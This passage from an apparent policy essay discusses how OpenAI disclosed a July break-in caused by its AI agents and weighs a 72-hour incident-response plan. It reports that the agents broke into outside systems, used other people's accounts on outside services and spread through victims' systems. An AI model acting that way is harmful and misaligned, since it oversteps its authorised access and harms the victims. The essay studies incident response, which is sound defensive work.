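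OpenAI disclosed its role in the July break-in in stages. It published preliminary findings on 21 July, a day after learning that its agents were responsible, added updates on 28 and 29 July, and released its technical report on 26 August. The later versions added important facts, such as the agents' use of other people's accounts on outside services. In August OpenAI wrote that an internal research model had been the main cause, whereas its first post had only named that model alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had waited for the technical report, the public would have learned of its involvement 36 days later.

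Warning in stages has drawbacks. Someone has to check each message, and a busy recipient may act on the first and miss the correction in the third. A developer may also feel that it has done its duty by sending the short warning, and never finish the full report. Giving a date for the full report in the first message would make it harder to drop the report unnoticed.

### The first 72 hours

One early-stage proposal for handling AI incidents divides the first 72 hours roughly by task. In the first hours, the developer would save its logs, record which model versions were involved, and pause access to the model where it can. It would then write a preliminary report that separates observations from inferences, ranks the possible explanations, and gives the developer's confidence in each. An independent evaluator with secure access to the evidence would check the report. Government officials,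 advised by experts, would decide whether to halt the model, warn other developers, or send technical details to the people whose software is at risk. By the third day, the developer or the authorities would tell the public whether access is suspended, who is investigating, and when to expect more information.

Much of the plan is sensible. Saving the evidence before anyone settles on an explanation makes it harder to choose one just because it is convenient, and it doesn't need to delay a phone call. The plan also keeps any stated uncertainty in the report as it passes from engineers to officials. That might have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's wording passed up through the agency largely unchanged.

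The independent evaluator is hard to bring in on time. OpenAI cooperated unusually well in July. Redwood Research says that the company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and thinks bringing in outsiders early is very valuable. Even so, the outside team arrived on the evening of 29 July, according to METR (2026), nine days after OpenAI had traced the break-in to its agents. An evaluator could start within 72 hours only if it and the developer had already agreed on the contract, security checks and access to records.

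The plan's main weakness is that the people at risk are told only after officials have assessed the case. That order works when a developer discovers a dangerous ability in its own laboratory and first needs to establish whether the finding is real and how far it could spread. It is too slow for a break-in that has already happened, because an agent can spread through a victim's systems within hours, as in July. The developer should phone the victim in the first hours, while its engineers are still saving the logs, and let the officials decide about warning everyone else.
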